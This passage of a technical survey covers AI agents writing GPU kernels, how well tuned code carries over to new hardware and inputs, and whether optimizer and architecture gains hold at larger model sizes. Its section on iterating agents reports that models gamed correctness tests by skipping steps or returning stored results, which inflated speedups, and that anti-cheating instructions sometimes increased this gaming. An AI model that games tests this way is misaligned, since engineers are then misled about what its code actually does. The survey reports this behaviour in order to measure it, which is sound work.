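Comparing a kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows makes it harder to inflate results with a slow baseline. Lin and colleagues found kernels that were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the hardware allows. A kernel that runs faster than the limit may have skipped some of the work. However, the limit is only an estimate. It depends on the dimensions of the inputs and ignores their values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. A chip that reduces its speed to save power may also never reach it.

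### Agents that keep trying

Letting agents test and revise their kernels produces much larger gains than single attempts, but also more false gains. Hari and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, gave agents 40 attempts at each of 59 problems. The best setup combined GPT-5.2 with a compact language for describing kernels. Its kernels averaged 5.34 times PyTorch's speed before review and 2.85 times afterwards. The review rejected 306 of up to 2,360 attempts, or about 13%.

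Unreviewed results were therefore about 87% too high. In GPT-5.5's single attempts, weak test inputs inflated the averages by about 17% at Level 1 and 3% at Level 2. Once one attempt contained a shortcut, later attempts tended to inherit it. Instructions not to cheat didn't reliably help. In one setup with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the number of attempts that gamed the test rose from 50 to 95 after the team added such instructions.

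The review rejected some valid solutions because they were built entirely from PyTorch's own operations and the study was about writing new kernels. An engineer who only wants faster code would keep them. In the same setup with GPT-5-mini, this exclusion alone reduced the average from 2.28 to 1.27. With GPT-5.2, most of the inflation came from kernels that gamed the test, for example by leaving out a step or returning a stored result.

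The remaining 2.85 isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 0.88, because the 59 problems were a selected subset and the accepted kernels could use 16-bit arithmetic on problems stated in 32-bit numbers. Some of the gain may therefore come from lower precision, which an engineer could also get by changing PyTorch's settings.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) used a harder baseline, PyTorch's compiler. A version of GPT-5 trained to write kernels averaged 0.81 times the compiler's speed in a single attempt. As part of a full agent, it averaged 2.12 times the compiler's speed and was faster on 72.9% of problems. The study was the company Makora's test of its own system, but the result supports the view that iteration produces real gains as well as false ones.

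None of these studies measured all three sources of inflation on the same kernels, so the three shares can't be added together. In single attempts, the baseline was the largest source. In Hari and colleagues' strongest setup, false kernels nearly doubled the average, and any weakness in the baseline would inflate it further. Zhang and colleagues warn that if an agent is told which hidden inputs its kernel failed on, it could adapt to those inputs without fixing the fault.

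### Kernels in production

The hardest baseline to beat is code that specialists have already tuned for a large service. Google's engineers had already optimized the Gemini training kernel that AlphaEvolve improved by 23%, which makes that gain more impressive than it looks beside a 100-fold speedup.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Atrex-Bench, a benchmark built from records of Alibaba's inference clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators. It covers 30 operators (operations such as attention) in 440 sizes, and weights each operator by its share of the clusters' computing time. Of the six agents tested, GPT-5.5 came closest to the hardware limit, reaching 10.7% of it. On the median operator, its kernels ran at 0.85 times the speed of the production kernel, while Claude Opus 4.7's ran at 0.99 times. The agents had to write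 in FlyDSL, a language they had hardly seen in training, so they might have done better in a more familiar one.

Agents often passed the tests without writing a kernel. Qwen3.7-Max produced correct output in 84.8% of cases, but its code spent only 43.8% of its running time in FlyDSL. Much of the remaining time went to calls to existing PyTorch or vendor code. Such calls are useful in a pipeline if they are fast, but Qwen3.7-Max's median result ran at only 0.19 times the speed of the production kernel.

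Yang and colleagues then built an agent that measures where a kernel loses time, consults a library of reference kernels and notes, and makes one type of change at a time. They tested it with Qwen3.7-Max and Claude Opus 4.7 on three operators. All six resulting kernels ran 6% to 31% faster than the production kernels, whereas the kernels the two models had written without the agent ran at 0.03 to 0.78 times production speed.

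This is good evidence that agents can improve on expert code, but each result comes from only one timed run. In the attention test, the production kernel reached only about 36% of the hardware limit, because the input had dimensions that a general-purpose kernel handles poorly. The agent tuned each of its kernels to a single input size, while the production kernels have to handle many, so the agent's kernels may lose part of their advantage at other sizes.

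## Tuned code moved to new machines and new inputs

Yang and colleagues' agent beat Alibaba's production kernels, but it tuned each kernel to one input size on one kind of chip. Since the 1990s, designers of autotuners have had to consider how well such results carry over to other machines and inputs. Most of them ship the search itself instead of a single tuned result, and the search runs again on each new machine. Later measurements support repeating the search on new machines, but a well-chosen setting often keeps most of its speed on new inputs.

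### ATLAS: a search at every installation

ATLAS speeds up the BLAS, a standard set of linear algebra routines, especially matrix multiplication. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) explains that experts took many months to tune these routines by hand, by which time the computer was usually becoming obsolete. ATLAS tunes them during installation, in one to two hours for each numerical precision.

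ATLAS starts its search by measuring the machine. It estimates the size of the fastest cache, the small memory closest to the processor, by reading from smaller and smaller stretches of memory until the speed jumps. It also checks whether the processor does better with a combined multiply-add instruction or separate ones, and counts roughly how many registers are available. These results narrow the choices for a code generator, which writes many versions of a small matrix multiplication with different block sizes, loop structures and instruction orders. ATLAS times them and keeps the fastest. Each timing covers enough work to be fairly repeatable even on a shared machine. If the routine will normally start without its data in the cache, ATLAS can clear the cache before timing it.

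The block size shows why the answer is hard to reuse. Multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes *N*³ multiplications, and simple code may fetch two numbers from slower memory for each one. ATLAS cuts the matrices into *B* × *B* blocks and reuses each block while it is in the fastest cache, which reduces the fetches to about

2*N*³/*B* + *N*²

Larger blocks mean fewer fetches, as long as they fit in the cache. Whaley and colleagues' rule is that the cache must hold one whole block, two columns of another and a small piece of the result. With 8-byte numbers, this allows *B* = 62 in a 32-kilobyte cache and *B* = 44 in a 16-kilobyte one. Code with *B* = 44 makes about 40% more fetches than necessary when moved to the larger cache. Moving code with *B* = 62 to the smaller cache is worse, because the block no longer fits and the processor has to fetch the same numbers repeatedly. ATLAS uses such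 rules only to choose which block sizes to time, because too many other effects interact with block size.

A new compiler can change which code runs fastest, even on the same hardware. The first version of GCC for Sun's UltraSPARC could use only 16 of the processor's 32 floating-point registers, so the best code at the time used about 16. When a later GCC could use all 32, ATLAS searched again and found a faster version.

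### FFTW and the price of a borrowed plan

FFTW computes Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. A large transform can be split into smaller ones in many ways, and FFTW includes about 150 pieces of code for the small cases. Its planner times many combinations and builds plans for large transforms from the best plans for small ones. This method can miss the fastest plan because a piece of code may run at a different speed inside a larger computation than alone.

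Frigo and Johnson reported in *FFTW* (1998) that the best split for a transform of size 1,024 was 8 × 8 × 16 on an UltraSPARC and 32 × 32 on DEC's Alpha. The number of arithmetic operations was a poor guide to speed, and the fastest plan did not have the fewest operations.

Frigo and Johnson's *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* (2005) measured how much speed was lost when a PowerPC G5 ran plans chosen on a Pentium IV, and vice versa. In both directions, using the other machine's plan reduced speed by at least 20% in a third or more of the cases. The largest loss was 40% on the G5 and 34% on the Pentium IV.

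FFTW can also choose a plan without timing anything, from a simple count of operations and memory accesses. On the G5, this lowered performance by a median of 20% and at most 72%. A plan from another machine was therefore better than one chosen by this estimate, but perhaps typically not by much.

FFTW users can save plans, and the saved plans are called wisdom. The FFTW manual advises users to recreate them every time they recompile a program, because recompiling may move the program's instructions to different addresses. It adds that the best plan can change even between two runs of the same program on identical hardware.

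### Tuning records for neural networks

AutoTVM, introduced in 2018, brought this approach to neural networks. It is part of TVM, an open-source compiler that turns a network into code for many kinds of chips. Experts wrote a template for each operation, leaving open choices such as how to divide the loops. AutoTVM used a statistical model to predict which choices would be fast, timed the most promising ones on the target chip, and used the timings to improve the model. Ansor, introduced in 2020, generated the program structures itself and improved them by evolutionary search. Its code ran networks up to 3.8 times as fast as the best earlier methods on an Intel CPU and up to 1.7 times as fast on NVIDIA GPUs.

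Both tools save tuning records, which list the operation, its dimensions, the target chip, the chosen settings and the measured time. TVM looks up AutoTVM's records by chip and dimensions. If it finds no match, it uses default settings and warns that the code may run much slower.

Old records are more useful as training data for the statistical model. With AutoTVM, records from earlier tasks made new searches 2 to 10 times as fast. TenSet, a 2021 collection of 52 million records from six hardware platforms, cut search time by up to a factor of ten. In both cases, the search still had to find the new answer, timing its final candidates on the target machine.

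### From one GPU to another

The most direct measurement for GPUs comes from a 2023 test with BAT, a benchmark suite for autotuners. Kernels tuned for one NVIDIA GPU were run on others with the same settings. They kept between 58.5% and 99.9% of the speed they could reach when tuned for the new GPU. The same parameters tended to matter on every GPU, but their best values differed.

Moving to a different manufacturer's chips can matter more. A 2024 study with the autotuner Kernel Tuner found that tuning improved four test kernels about tenfold on AMD GPUs and twofold on NVIDIA GPUs. It also found that settings tuned for NVIDIA were not the best for AMD. A team that moved its kernels to AMD without retuning them could therefore blame the chip for slowness caused by poor settings.

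Improvements from searches that change the code itself have carried over to new machines better than one might expect. GEVO, introduced in 2020, uses evolutionary search to edit GPU programs in LLVM's intermediate representation and tests the results. On an NVIDIA P100, it sped up a standard set of GPU programs by an average of 49% over the compiler's best output. In 2022, its developers applied it to two scientific programs that people had already optimized, one for aligning genetic sequences and one for simulating coronavirus infection. It sped up each by about 29%, and most of the edits also helped on other GPU architectures. That result covers only two programs and NVIDIA's chips, but it shows that a search on one chip can find improvements that also help on others.

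### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced the classic example of the opposite in the mid-1990s. He evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, using a chip that software can rewire. The search could use a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. It tested each variant by loading it onto the real chip, playing the tones and measuring the output. The circuit had no clock, the signal that digital circuits normally use to keep their parts in step.

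Nobody could fully explain how the winning circuit worked. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. It apparently relied on physical effects that digital designers normally ignore. When he loaded the design onto another part of the same chip, its performance dropped, but a short further search restored it.

The harness had scored the circuit on only one patch of silicon, so the circuit could depend on any property of that patch. In later experiments, Thompson scored each variant on several chips at different temperatures and obtained circuits that worked on all of them. A kernel search could similarly time each candidate on several machines, though each trial would then use more machine time.

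### New inputs on the same machine

Tuned settings seem to transfer better to new inputs than to new machines. Fursin, Cavazos and colleagues (2007) searched over compiler optimizations for small benchmark programs, each with 20 data sets. Most programs performed consistently across their data sets, but performance could vary much more when the compiler applied many optimizations at once.

A much larger experiment in 2010 used KDataSets, a new collection of 1,000 data sets for 32 programs, to look for one combination of compiler options per program that worked well across the data sets. Every program had a combination that reached at least 86% of the best possible speedup across the data sets with Intel's compiler, and at least 83% with GCC. Programs compiled with these combinations ran up to 1.71 times as fast as with Intel's highest standard setting, and up to 2.23 times as fast as with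 GCC's.

These figures show that good combinations exist, but a search won't necessarily find them. They came from comparing results across many data sets, which an agent can't do if it times its variants on a single input. *Practical Iterative Optimization for the Data Center*, by Fang, Xu and colleagues, still lists the fact that the best combination depends on the data as one of the main obstacles to using this kind of search.

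Code that reaches 86% of the best speedup can also be slower than untuned code when the best speedup is small. If the best speedup on some input is 2, 86% of it is 1.72, which is still a large gain, but if the best is 1.1, 86% of it is 0.95, which is a slowdown.

| What moved | Where it moved | Share of the best speed kept |
|---|---|---|
| FFTW plans | Pentium IV to PowerPC G5 | 60% in the worst case |
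| FFTW plans | PowerPC G5 to Pentium IV | 66% in the worst case |
| GPU kernel settings (BAT) | One NVIDIA GPU to another | 58.5% to 99.9% |
| Intel compiler options, one set per program | Across many data sets | At least 86% |
| GCC options, one set per program | Across many data sets | At least 83% |

The last two rows can't be compared fairly with the others, because their settings were chosen with knowledge of the new inputs. Both rows also concern compiler options, which are supposed to preserve a program's behavior on every input. An agent that rewrites code can specialize it much further to particular inputs. For example, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel was wrong on negative numbers. Even when a rewrite is correct, its benefit can depend on the inputs, as with the MiniSAT variants in *MAGPIE* that mostly lost their advantage on new problems.

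### The same program in a different environment

A measured speedup can change even if the machine, program and inputs stay the same. In *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) measured how much faster programs ran when GCC compiled them at its -O3 setting instead of -O2. They then varied two things that should not matter: the order in which the linker joined the program's files and the total size of the environment variables (settings, such as the user's name and home directory, that the operating system passes to every program).

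The size of the environment variables and the link order both changed the measured speedup from -O3, sometimes enough to reverse the conclusion about whether it helped. The operating system stores the environment variables next to the stack, where a program keeps its temporary data. A longer user name can therefore shift the stack, and data at different addresses may fit the cache better or worse. Link order similarly changes the addresses of the program's instructions. Mytkowicz and colleagues saw such effects on all three processors they tried, one of them simulated, and with both GCC and Intel's compiler. They also surveyed 133 recent papers from leading conferences and found that none of those with experimental results dealt with the problem adequately.

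This is a serious problem for code search, because almost any edit moves some of the code that follows it. If a useless edit happens to produce a good layout, it can look like an improvement, and the search will keep it. Timing the same compiled program another twenty times in the same environment may not expose the error, because every run uses the same layout.

As a remedy, Mytkowicz and colleagues propose randomizing the setup, for example by measuring each version under many link orders and environment sizes and comparing the averages. In 2013, a tool called Stabilizer went further and kept rearranging a program's memory layout while the program ran. With the layout randomized, its developers could not distinguish the overall benefit of LLVM's -O3 over -O2 from noise.

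These experiments used CPUs, and the size of the effect may be different on GPU kernels. But a training pipeline also runs a lot of CPU code, especially in the data loader, and layout alone might produce a gain of 1% or 2% there. Using a quieter machine, which sometimes improved CryptOpt's results, reduces timing noise but doesn't remove the bias from layout.

### Which gains travel

Gains from doing less work usually carry over to new machines and inputs. ATLAS's blocking is an example, since any machine with a cache benefits from fewer fetches from memory. Other examples are fusing kernels to save trips to memory, removing a redundant calculation and choosing a better algorithm. Gains from fitting code to a particular cache size, number of registers, input shape or instruction timing usually don't carry over. A single optimization can involve both kinds of gain, as ATLAS's does, because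 blocking still helps on a new machine but the block size has to be tuned again.

Reducing a program's work speeds it up only if that work was the bottleneck. Suppose a kernel needs 1 millisecond for arithmetic and 2 for moving data, and does both at once, so it takes 2 milliseconds. Fusion halves the data movement, which cuts the total to 1 millisecond. On a chip with four times the memory bandwidth and the same arithmetic speed, the original kernel would already take 1 millisecond, so fusion would save nothing, though it would do no harm. But a block size that doesn't suit the new chip can make the code slower than the version it replaced, so gains from fitting code to a particular chip need to be measured again before anyone relies on them.

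It is therefore worth asking an agent why its edit made the code faster, as well as by how much. An engineer can check an explanation such as "this removes one pass over the data" by counting the bytes moved. If the only explanation is that a setting of 96 was faster than 128, the engineer should keep the search script and rerun it on the next machine.

### Agents and the compiler beneath them

*KernelEvolve*, which describes Meta's agent system for writing kernels, estimates that optimizing kernels for one platform by hand takes two to eight weeks, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. If agents can do this work with little human effort, teams can tune for each chip separately, and it matters less if tuned code transfers poorly from one chip to another.

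So far, agents' skill varies with the chip. MultiKernelBench, a 2025 benchmark with 285 tasks for NVIDIA GPUs, Huawei's processors and Google's TPUs, found that language models did poorly on platforms that were rare in their training data. Newer models are far stronger, but a new chip will always start with few examples. *KernelCraft* (2026), a benchmark of agents writing kernels for new accelerators, notes that most such chips also lack a mature compiler, because engineers have to build the chip's constraints into the compiler by hand. Agents may be most useful on these chips, because there is no good existing code for them.

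Whether agents still need a compiler elsewhere is in dispute. TVM's developers argued in November 2026 that they do, because each agent would otherwise have to reinvent the same tools at every round of the search (quoted in Barber (2026), *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*). In their view, a compiler's main job is now to provide a shared representation of programs, with checkers for errors in memory access and synchronization. Choosing the optimizations is no longer its main job, and it should leave the agents free to explore. Apache TVM (2026) had already moved in this direction in June with TIRx, which leaves decisions about memory placement and synchronization in the source code, where an expert can control them. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, likewise expects models to run existing compilers and save what they learn as hints for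 the next compilation, much as autotuners save their records.

Others have found that such layers get in the way. The developers of the Together Compiler, an agent system that speeds up inference, tried giving their agents a compiler's representation of the code instead of the source. The agents reached higher speeds with the source, even though they spent about 20% of their time reading files, because the representation couldn't express some of the best optimizations. Hazy Research's *Retire the Abstractions* (2026) reports that agents with a good prompt can nearly automate writing a fast matrix multiplication without the usual layers of templates. The prompt still has to specify the low-level instructions and the overall design, so a person supplies much of what is specific to the chip.

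Portable code can run nearly as fast as specialized code. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, recently added a set of layers that don't depend on one kind of hardware. On NVIDIA's H100, their throughput was within 3.4% of the specialized version's on average across three models, according to PyTorchKR's *vLLM의 하드웨어에 구애받지 않는 모델* (2026). That gap is much smaller than the worst losses from borrowed settings, though it was measured on a chip that both versions support well.

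A search is also easier to trust when the compiler makes fewer hidden choices. Barber describes a change to Triton, a language for GPU kernels. Its compiler used to merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction automatically. Merging skips a rounding step, so a small edit elsewhere in a kernel could change its numerical results by affecting whether the compiler merged the two operations. OpenAI's engineers removed the automatic merging and used an AI agent to write the merged instruction explicitly into their own kernels. Other Triton users had to check their code for kernels that depended on the old behavior.

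## Searched training methods moved to larger models

A faster kernel has to stay faster on new chips and inputs, and a change to what a model learns must also keep its advantage on larger models and longer training runs. Few teams can search at full size, because a single full-size run may cost more than an entire search on small models. So researchers search on small models, called proxies, and expect the best method to work on larger ones. The evidence on how often it does comes from automated searches that predate agents and from studies that retested published ideas, most of them designed by people.

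### Architecture search against random choice

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. After Google researchers popularized it in 2017, a typical system proposed thousands of designs, trained each one on small images and used the scores to choose the next proposals. Some of the designs it found also worked well in larger models. In 2018, Google's NASNet beat the best hand-designed networks of the time on large images. It was built by stacking more copies of a building block found in a search on small images.

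It was less clear that the search was responsible. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same set of possible designs that the leading search methods used. Random search matched those methods on a language task and came close on an image task. In 2020, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci tested eight search methods on five image datasets. They compared each method with random designs from its own set, using the same training procedure. Many of the methods barely beat the average random design. Tricks in the training procedure affected accuracy more than the architecture did, and a new random seed could change how the designs ranked.

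People had already limited the options to good designs, so random choices did well. Measuring an agent's gains requires a similar control, such as random edits to the same settings with the same number of trials.

### Searches for the learning rule

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, left much less to human design. It started with empty programs, evolved them into whole learning programs using basic mathematical operations, and scored the candidates on small image-classification tasks. The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, and refinements such as averaging the weights over time. Its best program also beat a simple hand-designed network on datasets not used in the search. This was an impressive demonstration, but it gave no reason to expect improvements in large models.

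Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023, came from a similar search that started with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. The search scored candidate optimizers on small, quick tasks, and many of them overfit those tasks. The team therefore passed the promising ones through a series of larger tasks, then simplified the survivor by hand. Its update is

*w* ← *w* − η sign(β*m* + (1 − β)*g*)

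plus weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Here *m* is a running average of past gradients and *g* is the current one. Every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down, and the optimizer stores one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two.

Lion's developers reported large savings on image models. For language models, the best independent test is *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW, though its disadvantage widened as the models grew. The staged check had produced an optimizer that works in many settings and saves memory but does not train language models faster.

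VeLO, from 2022, replaced the formula with a neural network that turns gradients into updates. Google researchers trained it on many small tasks for about 4,000 TPU-months. They reported that it needed no tuning and usually beat tuned Adam, though it did worse on models far larger than those it was trained on. A 2023 re-evaluation found that one of its settings needed tuning for each problem, and that VeLO was neither faster than competing optimizers nor consistently better.

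### Transformer changes in a shared codebase

Nearly all large language models use the Transformer architecture, and researchers have published many changes to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented dozens of these changes in one Google codebase. Nearly every variant had about the same number of parameters or operations as the 223-million-parameter baseline, and almost all used the baseline's hyperparameters. The team pretrained each model and fine-tuned it on three language tasks. They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German, and ran five shorter pretraining runs per variant to measure how much results varied with the random seed.

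Most changes did not help. Those that did were usually small, such as a new activation function, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. One small change, SwiGLU, lowered the final loss from the baseline's 1.838 to 1.789 with almost no slowdown. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary architecture search, did worse than the baseline, with a final loss of 1.863 and 12% fewer steps per second. It only matched the baseline on English–German translation, even though its search had used that task.

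Fixed hyperparameters favor a baseline that people have tuned for years. To see how much this mattered, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one weak variant, the Universal Transformer. Its early loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed them. Poor tuning or faulty code might still explain some failures, but probably not most.

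Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They judged the models by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. After a correction for the number of comparisons, two of the six improvements remained.

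Training with one of these two, HybridNorm, broke down at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The other, Softpick, sets small attention weights to zero, so that the model ignores the less relevant words. It still helped at 3 billion parameters but fell from first place to sixth. The new leader had been seventh at 1.2 billion parameters, where its gain was too small to distinguish from noise. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, though that baseline was a single run.

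Even for Softpick, the evidence is a little weaker than the headline suggests, because the correction treats the noise level as known when it was estimated from three baseline runs. A test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the 0.0026 threshold for 19 comparisons.

The study also found that replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid function raised validation loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points. A search that accepted small increases in loss in exchange for speed could keep such a change.

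### Optimizers against a tuned AdamW

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from MLCommons, gives every entrant the same models, data, hardware and tuning budget, and measures the time to reach a target quality. Shampoo won the main track in 2024. It adjusts each weight matrix as a whole rather than one parameter at a time, and it trained about 28% faster than a tuned relative of AdamW. That was a solid gain, but far less than the doubling in speed that many papers on new optimizers claimed.

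The best-studied optimizer of this kind is Muon, which people designed and first showed to work in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. Muon averages past gradients into a matrix *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each independent direction. It then replaces this matrix with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which gives all directions equal strength.

Wen and colleagues compared Muon and nine other optimizers with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They showed that many earlier papers had used a weak baseline, AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made training up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. For their own comparison, they varied one hyperparameter at a time for each optimizer, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. At larger sizes,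 they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted, and for 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated those values from the smaller models.

They measured each optimizer's speedup by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best optimizers had a speedup of about 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to their results put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. The ranking of optimizers could also reverse during a run as the learning rate fell. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that Muon is typically fast only early in training, so a five-minute trial could overstate its advantage.

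Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed that the speedup shrinks as models grow. When they adjusted the learning rate to the dimensions of each matrix and reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width, Muon's speedup stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup fell below 1.1 at the largest size when they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW. Wen and colleagues had checked their extrapolated settings with a full search only for AdamW, so poor settings for Muon might explain part of the decline they saw.

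Later work mostly supports this explanation. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that loss fell with compute at almost the same rate under both optimizers, and that the other optimizer needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon throughout to reach the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. Their remedy, Hyperball, keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and of its updates fixed. They report a 20% to 30% speedup over ordinary weight decay on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

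Using the same settings for both methods can also exaggerate a gain. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a version of Muon that varies its weight decay during training. With the same settings for both versions, the new one appeared to save compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned both, the factor was 1.03. The remaining advantage grew with model size, but the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token, and most of the evidence for this trend comes from single runs.

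### Muon at large scale

Several of the largest recent models use Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses Muon for most of its parts to make training faster and more stable, and AdamW for a few others, including the input and output layers. Xin notes that Microsoft used Muon for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. These models show that Muon works at full size, but measuring how much it saves would take a second, equally expensive run with AdamW.

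The largest direct comparison is NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of up to 72 billion parameters. At that size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with twice the batch size. Muon averaged 63.5 on coding tests against AdamW's 59.0, but 80.8 on mathematics against AdamW's 84.0. The team set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of AdamW's updates instead of tuning each optimizer separately, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the result counts against the forecast that Muon's advantage would disappear by 7 billion parameters. The batches were far larger than in most small studies, and large batches favor Muon.

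The same project found a fault that became serious only in a larger model. SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, relies on statistics about past gradients, and its standard code refreshes part of them only about every ten steps. This made the loss oscillate temporarily in a 621-million-parameter model and made training diverge in an 8-billion-parameter one. Refreshing the statistics at every step, with the current gradient included, fixed the problem. An agent that looked only at the smaller model's final loss would have missed the early sign of this problem.

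Muon's matrix calculations add time to each step, so lower loss per step doesn't always mean less training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same loss sooner over much of training. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon did better in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models at equal time. The Muon code in that test took up over half the training time, which large-scale implementations can reduce considerably.

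Muon's advantage may also not survive fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW gave better results after fine-tuning, and that larger models reached this point with less data per parameter. But in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained with Muon remained ahead on four benchmarks at eight times the usual amount of data. Both findings could be right if the reversal takes even more data at that size. A search that measures only pretraining loss can't detect the reversal.

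### Gains that grow with scale

A search that tests ideas on a small proxy model can also reject a good one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute past innovations save. Most of the changes they tested saved less than a factor of two, and as a group the refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same factor at every size. The switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, saved more compute at lower losses. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

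The explanation lies in how loss falls with compute *C*. Above some minimum *L*₀, it roughly follows

*L* − *L*₀ = *A* × *C*⁻ᵃ

A new method that lowers *A* and leaves the exponent *a* unchanged saves the same factor of compute at every size, while one that raises *a* saves more as training gets larger. A method that raises *a* can still be worse than the baseline at small sizes. Suppose its efficiency relative to the baseline doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and the two break even at 10²⁰ operations. At 10¹⁷ operations, the new method needs eight times as much compute as the baseline, so any search on small models would discard it. At 10²³, it needs one eighth as much.

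Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers reaches a factor of 352 at 2023 levels of compute. They extrapolated this from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The 352 figure is therefore less certain than the finding that the gain grows with compute.

They also found that the separate savings from the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. An agent that logs twenty improvements of 1% each should therefore measure the final pipeline against the original, because the logged gains may add up to more than the actual improvement.

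### One gain under three trends

Suppose an agent finds a new optimizer that is 1.4 times as efficient as a tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, and its team plans to train a 70-billion-parameter model. A simple assumption is that the gain changes by a fixed power of model size *N*, in billions of parameters:

gain = 1.4 × (*N*/0.1)ᵏ

Setting *k* = −0.097 reproduces the drop in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1 that Wen and colleagues measured. Qiu and colleagues reported a constant speedup, which corresponds to *k* = 0. The table uses *k* = +0.097 for a growing speedup, a much gentler rise than the one from LSTMs to Transformers.

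| Trend | 0.1 billion | 1.2 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Constant | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Growing | 1.40 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 2.64 |

At 70 billion parameters, the new optimizer would need 35% more compute than AdamW under the shrinking trend, 29% less under the constant trend, and 62% less under the growing one. All three trends start from the same small-model result, so repeating it with more seeds would not help choose between them. Real trends may also bend, and a shrinking gain could level off once the two optimizers need equal compute, rather than become a loss.

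A sufficiently precise test at 1.2 billion parameters would separate the three trends. Precision matters because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By the same rule, speedups of 1.1x and 1.4x differ by only about 1.2% in loss. A badly chosen learning rate can easily cause an error of that size, which may be why careful studies of Muon reached different conclusions.

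### What the successful transfers had in common

Equal tuning removed more false gains than any other check. This was already clear from the LAMB optimizer. Its developers reported that it beat Adam on very large batches, but in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), a retuned Adam reached a loss of 1.277 at one such batch size, compared with LAMB's 1.342. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) found that the winner can change with batch size alone, so tuning has to match the intended setting.

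Tests at several model sizes caught different problems, including HybridNorm's breakdown and SOAP's divergence. These tests need little compute relative to the full run if the sizes are well chosen. When training data grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of model size, so training a model one thirtieth the size takes about 0.1% as much compute. Twenty runs at that size, enough to tune both the new method and the baseline a little, use about 2% of the full run's compute. A single run at one tenth the size uses another 1%. In autoresearch, improvements found at a depth of 12 layers also helped at 24, which is encouraging but covers only a small part of the increase in size to a large model.

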